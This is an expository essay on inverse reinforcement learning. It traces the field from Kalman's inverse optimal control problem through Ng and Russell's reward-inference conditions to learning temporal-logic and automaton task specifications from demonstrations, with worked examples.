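# Inverse reinforcement learning: from optimal control to Bayesian and maximum causal entropy methods, and from rewards to logical task specifications

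## What is inverse reinforcement learning trying to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. In IRL, the behaviour has been recorded and the reward is unknown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) restates his version as determining the reward that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of the environment. Rudolf Kalman had asked a related question in 1964, about which costs would make a given controller optimal, and control theorists call their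 version of the problem inverse optimal control.

Inverse reinforcement learning interests people in several fields. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that must merge into a congested freeway and so needs some model of what the driver in the next lane cares about.

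### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect:

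$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. The agent then reaches step $t$ and collects its reward with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum above. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build discounting in this way, with an extra end state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave.

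A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value from any state. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

and an optimal policy picks only actions that attain the maximum. If the states are few and the reward and dynamics are available, a computer can solve this by dynamic programming: start from any guess at the values, apply the right-hand side over and over, and stop when the numbers settle.

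Searching over every possible reward is hopeless in a large problem, so researchers usually build the reward from features, which are measurements chosen in advance. For driving these might be speed, distance to the next car, and collisions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take driving as their example of a task where people know roughly what matters but would struggle to write down how to trade one thing off against another. They assume a reward of the form $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ a list of unknown weights. The value of a policy from its starting point then splits into two parts:

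$$V^\pi=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average totals of each measurement along the paths the policy produces. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights. An observer can estimate the recorded agent's feature expectations by averaging over the record, without knowing the weights.

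The agent on record is the demonstrator. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of its states and actions, $\xi=s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$, and nobody has labelled it a success or a failure. Nor does it contain any rewards, an omission that, as Kang points out, is precisely what makes the problem inverse. If the demonstrator follows policy $\pi$ from a fixed starting state, the probability of a demonstration is

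$$\Pr(\xi\mid\pi)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Only the first factor depends on what the demonstrator wants. The second is a property of the world, so it is the same under every hypothesis about the task.

Arora and Doshi then define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP with its reward removed. In the classical version, the observer knows the dynamics, sees every state and action correctly, and assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Many of the differences between methods come from different definitions of "best explains".

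One could skip the reward and simply copy the policy. Adams and colleagues reserve the name apprenticeship learning for work whose final goal is a policy, whether or not it finds a reward along the way, and they concede that direct copying is often faster and less ambiguous. Their case for the reward is that a policy is tied to the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted. Change the dynamics and the copied policy may be a bad one, whereas a learner who has the reward can work out a new policy. (Later work on specifications disputes how well learned rewards survive such changes.)

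A small decision problem shows most of these pieces. An agent chooses once between two actions. The action "sure" always yields a coin, while "gamble" yields a prize with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9. Then the episode ends. As an MDP, this has a start state and three outcome states, and only three paths can occur: sure then coin, gamble then prize, and gamble then nothing. The observer knows the odds and sees the demonstrator's action and its outcome, but not how much the demonstrator values a coin or a prize. Because chance acts after the choice, a demonstration that ends with the prize reflects both a decision and luck, and the observer has to distinguish the two.

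### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

A reward that is zero everywhere solves every inverse problem that asks only for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. If $r=0$, then $V^\pi(s)=0$ for every policy and every state, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. In the coin-and-prize problem, a zero reward means that the demonstrator cares about neither, which fits any record of choices.

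This is reward ambiguity, and the zero reward is its most extreme case. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Neither does adding a constant $c$ to every reward, since in an endless discounted process that raises the value of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$. These changes do little harm because a learner who optimises the altered reward still does the right thing, whereas a learner who optimises the zero reward may do anything. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the reward should "differentiate clearly between desired and undesired policies", and a reward can make the observed behaviour optimal without doing this.

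More data does not remove the difficulty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They trace this observation to Russell in 1998, while Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal, and finds that the set of rewards compatible with them still contains a constant reward, which cannot distinguish their behaviour from worse behaviour. The paper therefore adds constraints and chooses from the remaining rewards one that ranks the demonstrators above a baseline, though this choice may not be unique.

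The step from reward to behavior is also ambiguous, though this gets less attention. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia observe that a fixed reward can leave many policies optimal. Under the zero reward, for example, picking actions at random and repeating one action forever are both optimal. So a hypothesis about the reward does not by itself imply a probability for the demonstrations. To compare hypotheses by how well they predict the demonstrations, an observer has to add a rule that assigns each reward a single policy.

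### Tasks as sets of paths

All of this assumes that the goal is to recover a number for each state and action, which suits some tasks badly. One line of research repeatedly uses the example of a robot that can try to move up, down, left or right on a grid of coloured tiles. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), the robot must reach a yellow recharge tile, never touch a red lava tile, and, after stepping on blue water, visit a brown drying tile before going to a yellow one.

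Later papers keep the task and vary the details. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use an 8-by-8 grid, allow ten time steps, and make the robot slip to the left with probability 1/32 whatever it tries to do. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the same grid size and probability, but a wind pushes the robot downward and the planning horizon is 15 steps. In its opening example, the robot tries to go left, slips into the water, and makes a detour to a drying tile before carrying on. A direct route to a recharge tile was open, so to an observer who knows about the lava and the recharging but not the drying rule, the detour looks odd and suggests that the task has another part.

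The drying rule is hard to express as an ordinary reward. A robot on a yellow tile has done well if it is dry and badly if it is wet, but its position does not show which. The task is non-Markovian, meaning that success depends on the path the robot took. A designer who knows the task can fix this by adding a "wet" flag to the state. But an observer trying to infer the task does not yet know which flags it needs, and adding the entire history makes the number of states grow exponentially with path length.

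A specification is a set of acceptable paths, with no numerical rewards attached. For paths of fixed length $\tau$, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia write $\varphi\subseteq(A\times S)^\tau$, and a path satisfies the specification if it belongs to the set. One can still treat the specification as a reward that is 1 at the end of an acceptable path and 0 at the end of any other. The coin-and-prize problem has three possible paths and therefore eight possible specifications, including "get the prize" (one path) and "come away with something" (two paths).

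The ambiguity remains when a set of paths, rather than a reward, specifies the task. Every policy satisfies the set of all paths with certainty, and no policy can satisfy the empty set, so all policies are equally good under either set, just as they are under a zero reward.

Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, argues that a specification classifies behaviour as good or bad independently of the dynamics, which then determine only how risky each good path is. He acknowledges that this claim depends on a shared vocabulary for what the robot observes. "Avoid lava", for example, allows different sequences of grid positions on different maps, but the set of acceptable colour sequences stays the same. A labelling function usually supplies this vocabulary by assigning to each state the basic facts that hold there, such as "yellow" or "red". *Temporal Logic Guided Universal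 Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labelling function as a set of event detectors with which a robot can determine whether it has met a specification.

Nobody wants to list the paths one by one, so researchers write specifications in a compact notation. One option is temporal logic, which extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three in the 2017 paper, all of which look backwards along the path:

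- $H\,a$, "historically $a$": $a$ has held at every step so far.
- $P\,a$, "once $a$": $a$ has held at some step so far.
- $a\;S\;b$, "$a$ since $b$": $b$ has held at some step, and $a$ has held at every step after the last time it did.

The whole grid task is then one formula, which an observer checks at the end of the path:

$$H(\neg\text{red})\ \wedge\ P(\text{yellow})\ \wedge\ H\big((\text{yellow}\wedge P\,\text{blue})\Rightarrow(\neg\text{blue}\;S\;\text{brown})\big).$$

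The first part forbids lava and the second requires a recharge. The third forbids the robot from stepping on yellow after touching blue (water) until it has visited brown to dry off. The sequence blue, brown, yellow passes. The sequence blue, yellow fails because the robot never visited brown, and brown, blue, yellow fails because the robot touched water after drying off.

The other common notation is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to exactly one next state, and it accepts the sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. For the formula above five states are enough. They record whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged, plus one state for irreversible failure:

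| Current state | Reads blue | Reads brown | Reads yellow | Reads red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, not recharged (start) | Wet, not recharged | no change | Dry, recharged | Failed |
| Wet, not recharged | no change | Dry, not recharged | Failed | Failed |
| Dry, recharged (accepting) | Wet, recharged | no change | no change | Failed |
| Wet, recharged (accepting) | no change | Dry, recharged | Failed | Failed |
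| Failed | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Blank tiles do not change the automaton's state. The formula and the automaton accept exactly the same colour sequences, but the automaton makes the necessary memory explicit by including in the task description the "wet" flag that an ordinary reward lacked. This is one reason Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose DFAs for their 2021 experiments.

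### A second history?

Research on inferring specifications is much younger than research on inferring rewards. Researchers turned to specifications mainly because they combine cleanly and have built-in memory. In section 1.5 of the December 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that the development of this newer literature "mirrors the historical path taken in reward based research". They name three stages: optimal control, where the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so; Bayesian inference, where the observer assigns probabilities to candidate tasks; and maximum entropy, where the observer assumes no more about behaviour than the data require.

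They assign two papers to the optimal control stage: Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Interpretable apprenticeship learning with temporal logic specifications* (2017) and Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Explaining multi-stage tasks by learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2020). They assign two more to the Bayesian stage: Shah, Kamath, Shah and Li's *Bayesian inference of temporal task specifications from demonstrations* (2018) and Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's *Predictive runtime monitoring for mobile robots using logic-based Bayesian intent inference* (2021). For maximum entropy, they cite only the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, who are also two of the four authors making the claim.

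This one-sentence remark, from a related-work section, may only mean that people working on specifications borrowed from the same three groups of methods. More interestingly, it could mean that they also adopted those methods in the same order, and perhaps for the same reasons. The publication years alone don't establish an order, since the second optimal control paper came out two years after the first Bayesian one.

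## What did control theorists ask in 1964, and what did they find?

Optimal control comes first in the proposed sequence, and its work on rewards began with machines. A control engineer has a plant (the physical system under control, such as an aircraft) and wants a rule that turns measurements of the plant into commands. Optimal control theory derives such a rule from a cost function. By the early 1960s computers could derive the rule quickly, but nobody had a good way to choose the cost function. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) describes designers who picked a cost function, computed the controller, looked at how the plant behaved, and changed the cost function until they liked the result, so the real criterion was their own judgment.

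One response was to work backwards from the controller. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in the ten-page memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria lead to a given policy and solved some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* settled the question for an important class of systems. In a passage that Obermayer and Muckler quote, Kalman hoped to find "general properties shared by all optimal control laws". He wanted to use them to separate controllers that are optimal for some criterion from those that are optimal for none, not to discover what anyone wanted.

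### The regulator and its inverse

Kalman studied the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The state $x$ is a list of numbers that record how far the plant is from its target, and the command $u$ pushes it back:

$$\dot x = Ax+Bu,\qquad J=\int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x+u^\top R u\big)\,dt.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ define the dynamics, which are deterministic. $Q$ sets the penalty for being off target and $R$ the penalty for control effort. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the controller that minimises $J$ is optimal in the sense of the previous section.

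The lowest achievable cost from state $x$ has the form $x^\top P x$, which plays the part of $V^*$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$0=\min_u\big[x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru+2x^\top P(Ax+Bu)\big].$$

The bracket is quadratic in $u$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best command, $u=-Kx$ with $K=R^{-1}B^\top P$. Substituting this back gives the Riccati equation, $A^\top P+PA-PBR^{-1}B^\top P+Q=0$. An engineer who has chosen $Q$ and $R$ solves it for $P$ and computes $K$ from $P$. Kalman asked the inverse question of whether a given $K$ that stabilises the plant is optimal for some $Q$ and $R$.

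Kalman limited the question to plants with constant coefficients, one command, and a state that the controller measures in full. He also required that the command can steer every part of the state and that the control law responds to every part of it. Some restriction on the cost is unavoidable because, as Obermayer and Muckler point out, even an unstable system is optimal for some cost if any cost is allowed. Kalman required $R$ to be positive, which excludes the all-zero cost.

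With one state and one command, the whole problem reduces to a line of algebra. Let $\dot x=ax+bu$, $u=-kx$, and let the cost be $\int(qx^2+ru^2)\,dt$. Then $k=bp/r$, and the Riccati equation is $2ap-b^2p^2/r+q=0$. Replacing $p$ by $rk/b$ gives

$$\frac{q}{r}=k\Big(k-\frac{2a}{b}\Big).$$

Take $a=b=1$, a plant whose state grows exponentially if nobody acts. Under the controller $\dot x=(1-k)x$, so stability requires $k>1$. But $q$ is non-negative only if $k\ge 2$. A controller with $k=1.5$ is therefore stable and yet optimal for no cost of this form. The totals for a plant that starts at $x=1$ show what is wrong with it:

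| Gain $k$ | Total squared error $\int x^2dt$ | Total squared effort $\int u^2dt$ | Implied $q/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

The gain of 1.5 looks thrifty, but the state returns so slowly that the controller spends more effort in total than a gain of 2 would, and it leaves twice the error. Whatever prices one puts on error and effort, a gain of 2 is cheaper. A gain of 3 also spends more effort than a gain of 2, but it halves the error in exchange, and that is the right trade when error costs three times as much as effort. (The gain of 2 is a borderline case. When error costs nothing, the cheapest policy is to do nothing and let the state grow, so 2 is optimal only among controllers that bring the state back to zero.)

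An observer who sees $k=3$ learns only that $q/r=3$, because the scale of a cost or reward does not affect behaviour.

### The return difference

Kalman's general answer uses an older idea from feedback engineering. Cut the loop where the command enters the plant, and feed in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ and height one. The wave passes through the plant and then the controller, and it arrives back at the cut with a different height and timing. The return difference is the signal that went in minus the signal that came back:

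$$F(i\omega)=1+K(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B.$$

Engineers cared about this number because feedback multiplies the effect of small changes in the plant's components by $1/|F|$. If $|F|$ is above one, feedback makes the system less sensitive to a part that drifts or was mismeasured.

Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at all frequencies. As Obermayer and Muckler explained, this means that a control law is optimal exactly when adding feedback reduces the effect of component variations.

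In the scalar case the condition reproduces the earlier answer:

$$|F(i\omega)|^2=\frac{\omega^2+(bk-a)^2}{\omega^2+a^2}=1+\frac{q}{r}\cdot\frac{b^2}{\omega^2+a^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at least one at every frequency exactly when $q/r$ is not negative. With $a=b=1$ and $k=1.5$, $|F|$ is 0.5 at zero frequency and stays below one throughout. With $k=3$, it starts at 2 and falls towards one as the frequency rises. To see the practical difference, suppose an operator adds a constant signal to the command, so that the state settles at a new level. If $b$ is 1 per cent larger than the engineer thought, that level shifts by about 2 per cent when $k=1.5$ and about half a per cent when $k=3$.

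Because Kalman restricts the cost, a controller can fail his test of optimality. If the zero reward were allowed, every controller would be optimal.

### Pilots as controllers

Obermayer and Muckler soon applied the inverse problem to people. They asked what criterion a human operator is optimizing, assuming the operator performs optimally. They took published linear models of people in tracking tasks, where the operator works a control to keep a displayed error near zero. They then joined each model to the system the person was controlling and computed the weights that would make the combination optimal.

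For the simplest models they derived $Q=K(K+2a)$, the formula above with $r=b=1$ and a plant that settles by itself at rate $a$. Any positive gain gives a positive weight in such a plant, so these models could hardly fail, but the more complicated ones often did. All eight models based on one set of pilot data from J. J. Adams produced a negative weight, which would mean the pilot found some kind of error desirable.

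Obermayer and Muckler offered two explanations for the negative weight that don't require pilots to be irrational. A pilot might be minimising something that isn't quadratic, such as the absolute size of the error. Or the fitted model might omit a quantity that the pilot was responding to, such as a higher derivative of the error. When they added a moderate response to such a quantity to one model, the negative weight disappeared. They had also ignored the pilot's reaction delay, because the theory couldn't include it, and their data covered few people. I find the omitted-quantity explanation plausible, but a result from one model doesn't establish it.

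### Several commands, other costs

With more than one command a new obstacle appears. Since $K=R^{-1}B^\top P$, the matrix $RKB$ equals $B^\top PB$ and must be symmetric. Kalman never met this condition, because with one command $RKB$ is a single number. Suppose instead that there are two states and two commands, that $B$ is the identity, and that

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $2\pm i$, whereas $R^{-1}P$ has only real eigenvalues for any admissible $R$ and $P$. So no choice of $Q$ and $R$ makes this controller optimal, whatever $A$ is. Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler's *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* (1973) extended the theory to several commands and to systems that change over time, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions in terms of $K$ and $B$.

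Kreindler and Jameson (1972) had already shown that if the cost may include a term that multiplies state by command, every linear feedback controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the scalar example, the cost $\int(u+kx)^2dt$ is zero if $u=-kx$ and positive otherwise, so it can make any gain $k$ optimal, including 1.5 and even gains that leave the plant unstable. But such a cost only restates the controller, so an observer who infers it learns nothing about why the controller acts as it does.

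Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, dropped linearity. Let the dynamics be $\dot x=h(x,u)$, the known control law $u=v(x)$, the unknown cost rate $g(x,u)$, and the lowest achievable total cost $f(x)$. Leaving out dependence on time, the Bellman equation splits in two:

$$g(x,v(x))+\nabla f(x)\cdot h(x,v(x))=0,$$

$$\nabla_u g+\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla f(x)=0\quad\text{at }u=v(x).$$

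The first equation sets the cost incurred at each moment equal to the rate at which the remaining cost falls. The second means that no small change to the command would lower the total cost. Casti eliminated $f$ and obtained a differential equation for $g$ alone, though he conceded that it has limited value until one restricts the form of $g$.

For the linear regulator with a fixed weight on control, his equations give a unique $Q$ only when there are as many commands as states and $B$ is invertible. Most machines don't meet that condition. A cart on a track has two state variables, position $y$ and velocity $\dot y$, but only one command, the force on it. Adding $2\tau y\dot y$ to its cost rate, for some small positive number $\tau$, raises the cost rate when the cart moves away from the origin and lowers it when the cart moves back. The extra term is the rate of change of $\tau y^2$, so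 its total depends only on where the cart starts and ends, and is the same for every controller that brings the cart from a given start to rest at the origin. The best controller is therefore unchanged, and nobody can detect the extra term by watching it.

### A test that a computer can run

Once $K$ is known, the inverse problem is easier in one respect than the forward problem. The Riccati equation multiplies unknown matrices together, but substituting $B^\top P=RK$ removes the products:

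$$B^\top P=RK,\qquad A^\top P+PA-K^\top RK+Q=0,$$

$$P\succeq0,\quad Q\succeq0,\quad R\succ0.$$

The symbol $\succeq 0$ means that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and $\succ 0$ means that all its eigenvalues are positive. Every equation is now linear in $P$, $Q$ and $R$. Such conditions are called linear matrix inequalities, and their solutions form a convex set. Standard software can search this set reliably and either return weights that explain the controller or establish that none exist. For the scalar controller with $k=1.5$, the equations force $p=1.5r$ and $q=-0.75r$, so the controller fails the test, as it should.

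Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, give the discrete-time form of this test and trace it to a 1994 book by Stephen Boyd and co-authors. They then use it for a new purpose, fitting a working controller to only a few noisy demonstrations. Ordinary curve fitting may return a controller that fails to stabilize the plant, so they require the fitted $K$ to be optimal for some $Q$ and $R$. Because $K$ is now unknown too, the constraint again contains products of unknowns, and the problem is no longer convex. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting $K$ and adjusting the weights, holding the other fixed each time, and it may not find the best answer.

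In simulations with four states, two commands and a noisy demonstrator, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller with infinite cost, while the constrained method never did. Palan and colleagues use optimality as prior knowledge about what sensible controllers look like. They do not claim to have found the demonstrator's true cost function, which they note is not unique even up to scale.

### When the dynamics are unknown

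The classical theory assumed that the controller is exactly optimal and that the observer knows the dynamics and the complete controller, not just samples of its behaviour. *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020) treats inverse reinforcement learning as the modern, machine-learning branch of this tradition. Ng and Russell published their version for MDPs in 2000. Meanwhile, control theorists continued to work on the linear problem, allowing for noise, partly hidden states and unknown time horizons. Much recent work no longer assumes that the dynamics are known.

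That loss is serious because the observed behaviour no longer determines even the ratio of the weights, $q/r$. Suppose an observer of the scalar system sees the state decay as $e^{-2t}$ under the command $u=-3x$. The observer can infer that $k=3$ and $a-3b=-2$, but many pairs $(a,b)$ satisfy the second equation. For example, $a=b=1$ gives $q/r=3$, while $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.5$ produce the same behaviour with $q/r=15$.

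Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, accept this ambiguity. From a single trajectory, varied enough to reveal the gain, they look for any combination of dynamics and weights that reproduces the expert's behaviour, so the weights they find may differ from the expert's own. They recast the search as a convex problem and prove that their algorithm converges at a rate of $O(1/k)$, where $k$ here is the number of iterations. In simulations it converged about ten times faster than an established gradient-based method.

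A deadline can provide the missing information. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, study tasks that end at a fixed time, where the optimal gain usually changes as the end approaches. For the scalar plant with $a=b=1$, $q/r=3$ and no penalty on the final state, the gain is close to 3 long before the deadline, and the state changes at a rate of $-2$ times its size. At the deadline the gain is zero, because control can no longer reduce any later penalty, and the rate is $+1$ times the state's size. The rate is always $a-bk(t)$, so plotting it against the gain gives a straight line with intercept $a=1$ and slope $-b=-1$. These two points determine the line, so an observer can recover the dynamics without seeing the plant run uncontrolled.

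Yu and Ni prove a version of this for several states and commands. It requires demonstrations that start from sufficiently varied states and a gain that varies in every command direction. To also recover the weights, they fix the overall scale and assume that the penalty on the final state is a known multiple of $Q$. Without that last assumption, hidden terms like the cart's $2\tau y\dot y$ reappear whenever there are fewer commands than states. Under these assumptions, a further condition on the remaining weights guarantees a unique answer. When measurements are noisy, their estimates still converge to the true values as the data improve, but the error bounds grow rapidly if the gain barely changes.

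Both methods still model the expert as an exact optimiser of a quadratic cost. Yu and colleagues suggest that their method finds the closest linear-quadratic approximation to an expert who does not fit this model. Yu and Ni allow for errors in the measurements but not in the expert's choices.

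## How did the inverse problem become one of learning a reward from demonstrations?

Kalman's question starts from a complete controller, but someone who watches an animal forage or a person drive has only a record of their behavior. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) proposed working from such a record.

One motive was scientific. Nobody can see the rewards that people and animals respond to, and according to LessWrong, Russell hoped the inverse problem would offer a way to reverse-engineer them. Biomechanics provided some precedent. Abbeel and Ng point out that simple rewards in that field often account for complicated behaviour. In 1984, for example, Hogan explained primates' limb movements by assuming that they minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. But researchers usually built these rewards by hand.

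The other motive was to teach machines. Abbeel and Ng report from conversations with engineers in industry that people adjusted a reward by hand until the behaviour looked right, much as designers in the 1960s had adjusted their cost functions. Demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying a reward for it. For example, a parent teaches a young adult to drive by demonstrating, without stating a reward function. Replaying the parent's exact movements would be useless, though, because the traffic is different on every trip.

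### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Russell formulated the proposal mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their simplest case, the observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy. There are $n$ states, and the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list $R$ of $n$ numbers. We relabel the actions in each state so that the demonstrator always chooses $a_1$. Row $s$ of the table $P_a$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$.

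The value of the demonstrator's policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

$$V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

The inverse exists whenever $\gamma<1$. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy. Multiplying by $R$ adds up the rewards from those visits.

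By the Bellman equation, the policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ attains the maximum in every state. The agent collects $R(s)$ whatever it does in $s$, so the comparison depends only on where each action leads: $P_{a_1}V$ must be at least $P_aV$ in every row. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the same steps. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition,

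$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every other action }a,$$

where the inequality applies to each entry separately. An entry compares following the policy with taking action $a$ once and then going back to the policy. If no single deviation of this kind helps from any state, no longer series of deviations helps either.

In the coin-and-prize problem, let the coin be worth $c$, the prize $z$, and getting nothing zero. Since the gamble pays off one time in ten, the condition at the start is

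$$c-0.1\,z\ \ge\ 0.$$

The demonstrator has no choices left after the outcome, so the outcome states add no further condition. An observer who sees the demonstrator choose "sure" therefore learns only that the coin is worth at least a tenth of the prize. This is consistent with a demonstrator who likes both ($c=1$, $z=5$), dreads the prize ($c=1$, $z=-50$), or dislikes both ($c=-1$, $z=-20$).

The solutions always include every constant reward, because each row of $P_{a_1}-P_a$ sums to zero. For some policies, these are the only solutions. Suppose an agent always alternates between two rooms, A and B, although it could stay in either. Leaving A is optimal only if B has at least as high a value, and leaving B is optimal only if A does. The two values must therefore be equal, and so must the rewards. A courier carrying parcels from A to B has a good reason to alternate, but as with the wet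 robot, no reward on rooms alone can represent that reason. The state must also record whether the courier is holding a parcel.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the solutions geometrically. They treat each row of the matrix $(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$ as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A non-zero reward defines a plane through the origin, and the reward fits if all the points lie on one side of the plane or on it. When some plane has every point strictly on one side, it can be tilted slightly and still work, so infinitely many different rewards make the policy strictly better than its rivals. Otherwise the demonstrator's policy can at best tie with another. (They also list a case in which no non-zero reward works, but the constant rewards rule it out.)

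### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell wanted a single answer, so they added two preferences. The reward should separate the demonstrator's action from the next best one as widely as possible, and it should be simple. Writing $F_{a,s}$ for row $s$ of the matrix for action $a$, they solve

$$\max_R\ \sum_{s}\ \min_{a\ne a_1}F_{a,s}R\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|\qquad\text{subject to}\quad F_{a,s}R\ge0,\quad |R(s)|\le R_{\max}.$$

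Without the cap $R_{\max}$, doubling the reward repeatedly would increase the separation without limit. The $\lambda$ penalty increases with the total size of the reward and tends to make the reward exactly zero in most states. The formula contains minima and absolute values, but one can rewrite it as a linear program by replacing each minimum with a new variable that may not exceed any of the quantities inside it, and treating the absolute values in a similar way. Standard software solves such programs quickly even when they are large.

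Both preferences are heuristics, and the coin-and-prize problem shows how much they add. With a cap of 1, the program maximises $c-0.1z-\lambda(|c|+|z|)$ after seeing "sure":

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Coin | Prize | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 1 | −1 | loves coins, hates prizes |
| between 0.1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | loves coins, indifferent to prizes |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | cares about nothing |

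No choice of penalty produces the reward of an ordinary demonstrator who values a prize five times as much as a coin but takes the coin because the chance of a prize is too low. This error is harmless until the odds change. If the chance of a prize rose to one half, the demonstrator would gamble, since the gamble would be worth 2.5 coins on average, but a machine using any reward from the first two rows would still take the coin. Ng and Russell, in a sentence that The Gradient quotes, call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That may be true of the demonstrator's own reward, but it need not be true of a reward that a heuristic has picked from a large set.

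They tested their algorithms on simple problems, some with finitely many states and some continuous. The Gradient reproduces an example in which only one state has a non-zero reward, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler estimate. This example suits a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

For continuous problems, Ng and Russell build the reward from features and check the conditions only at sampled states. They penalise violations instead of forbidding them, because the chosen features may be unable to make the policy exactly optimal. Features also reduce the ambiguity. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives an example with two states, one step, and a demonstrator who takes the same action in both states. If the reward is a weight times a single feature that marks this action, every positive weight up to the cap fits, so the rewards that fit differ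 only in scale. If each state and action had its own reward value, the rewards that fit could differ in many more ways.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only a finite set of demonstrations. It starts with a random policy and estimates the value of the demonstrator's paths and the random policy's paths under any proposed reward weights. A linear program then chooses the weights that most favour the demonstrator. The algorithm finds an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the policies compared with the demonstrator, and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

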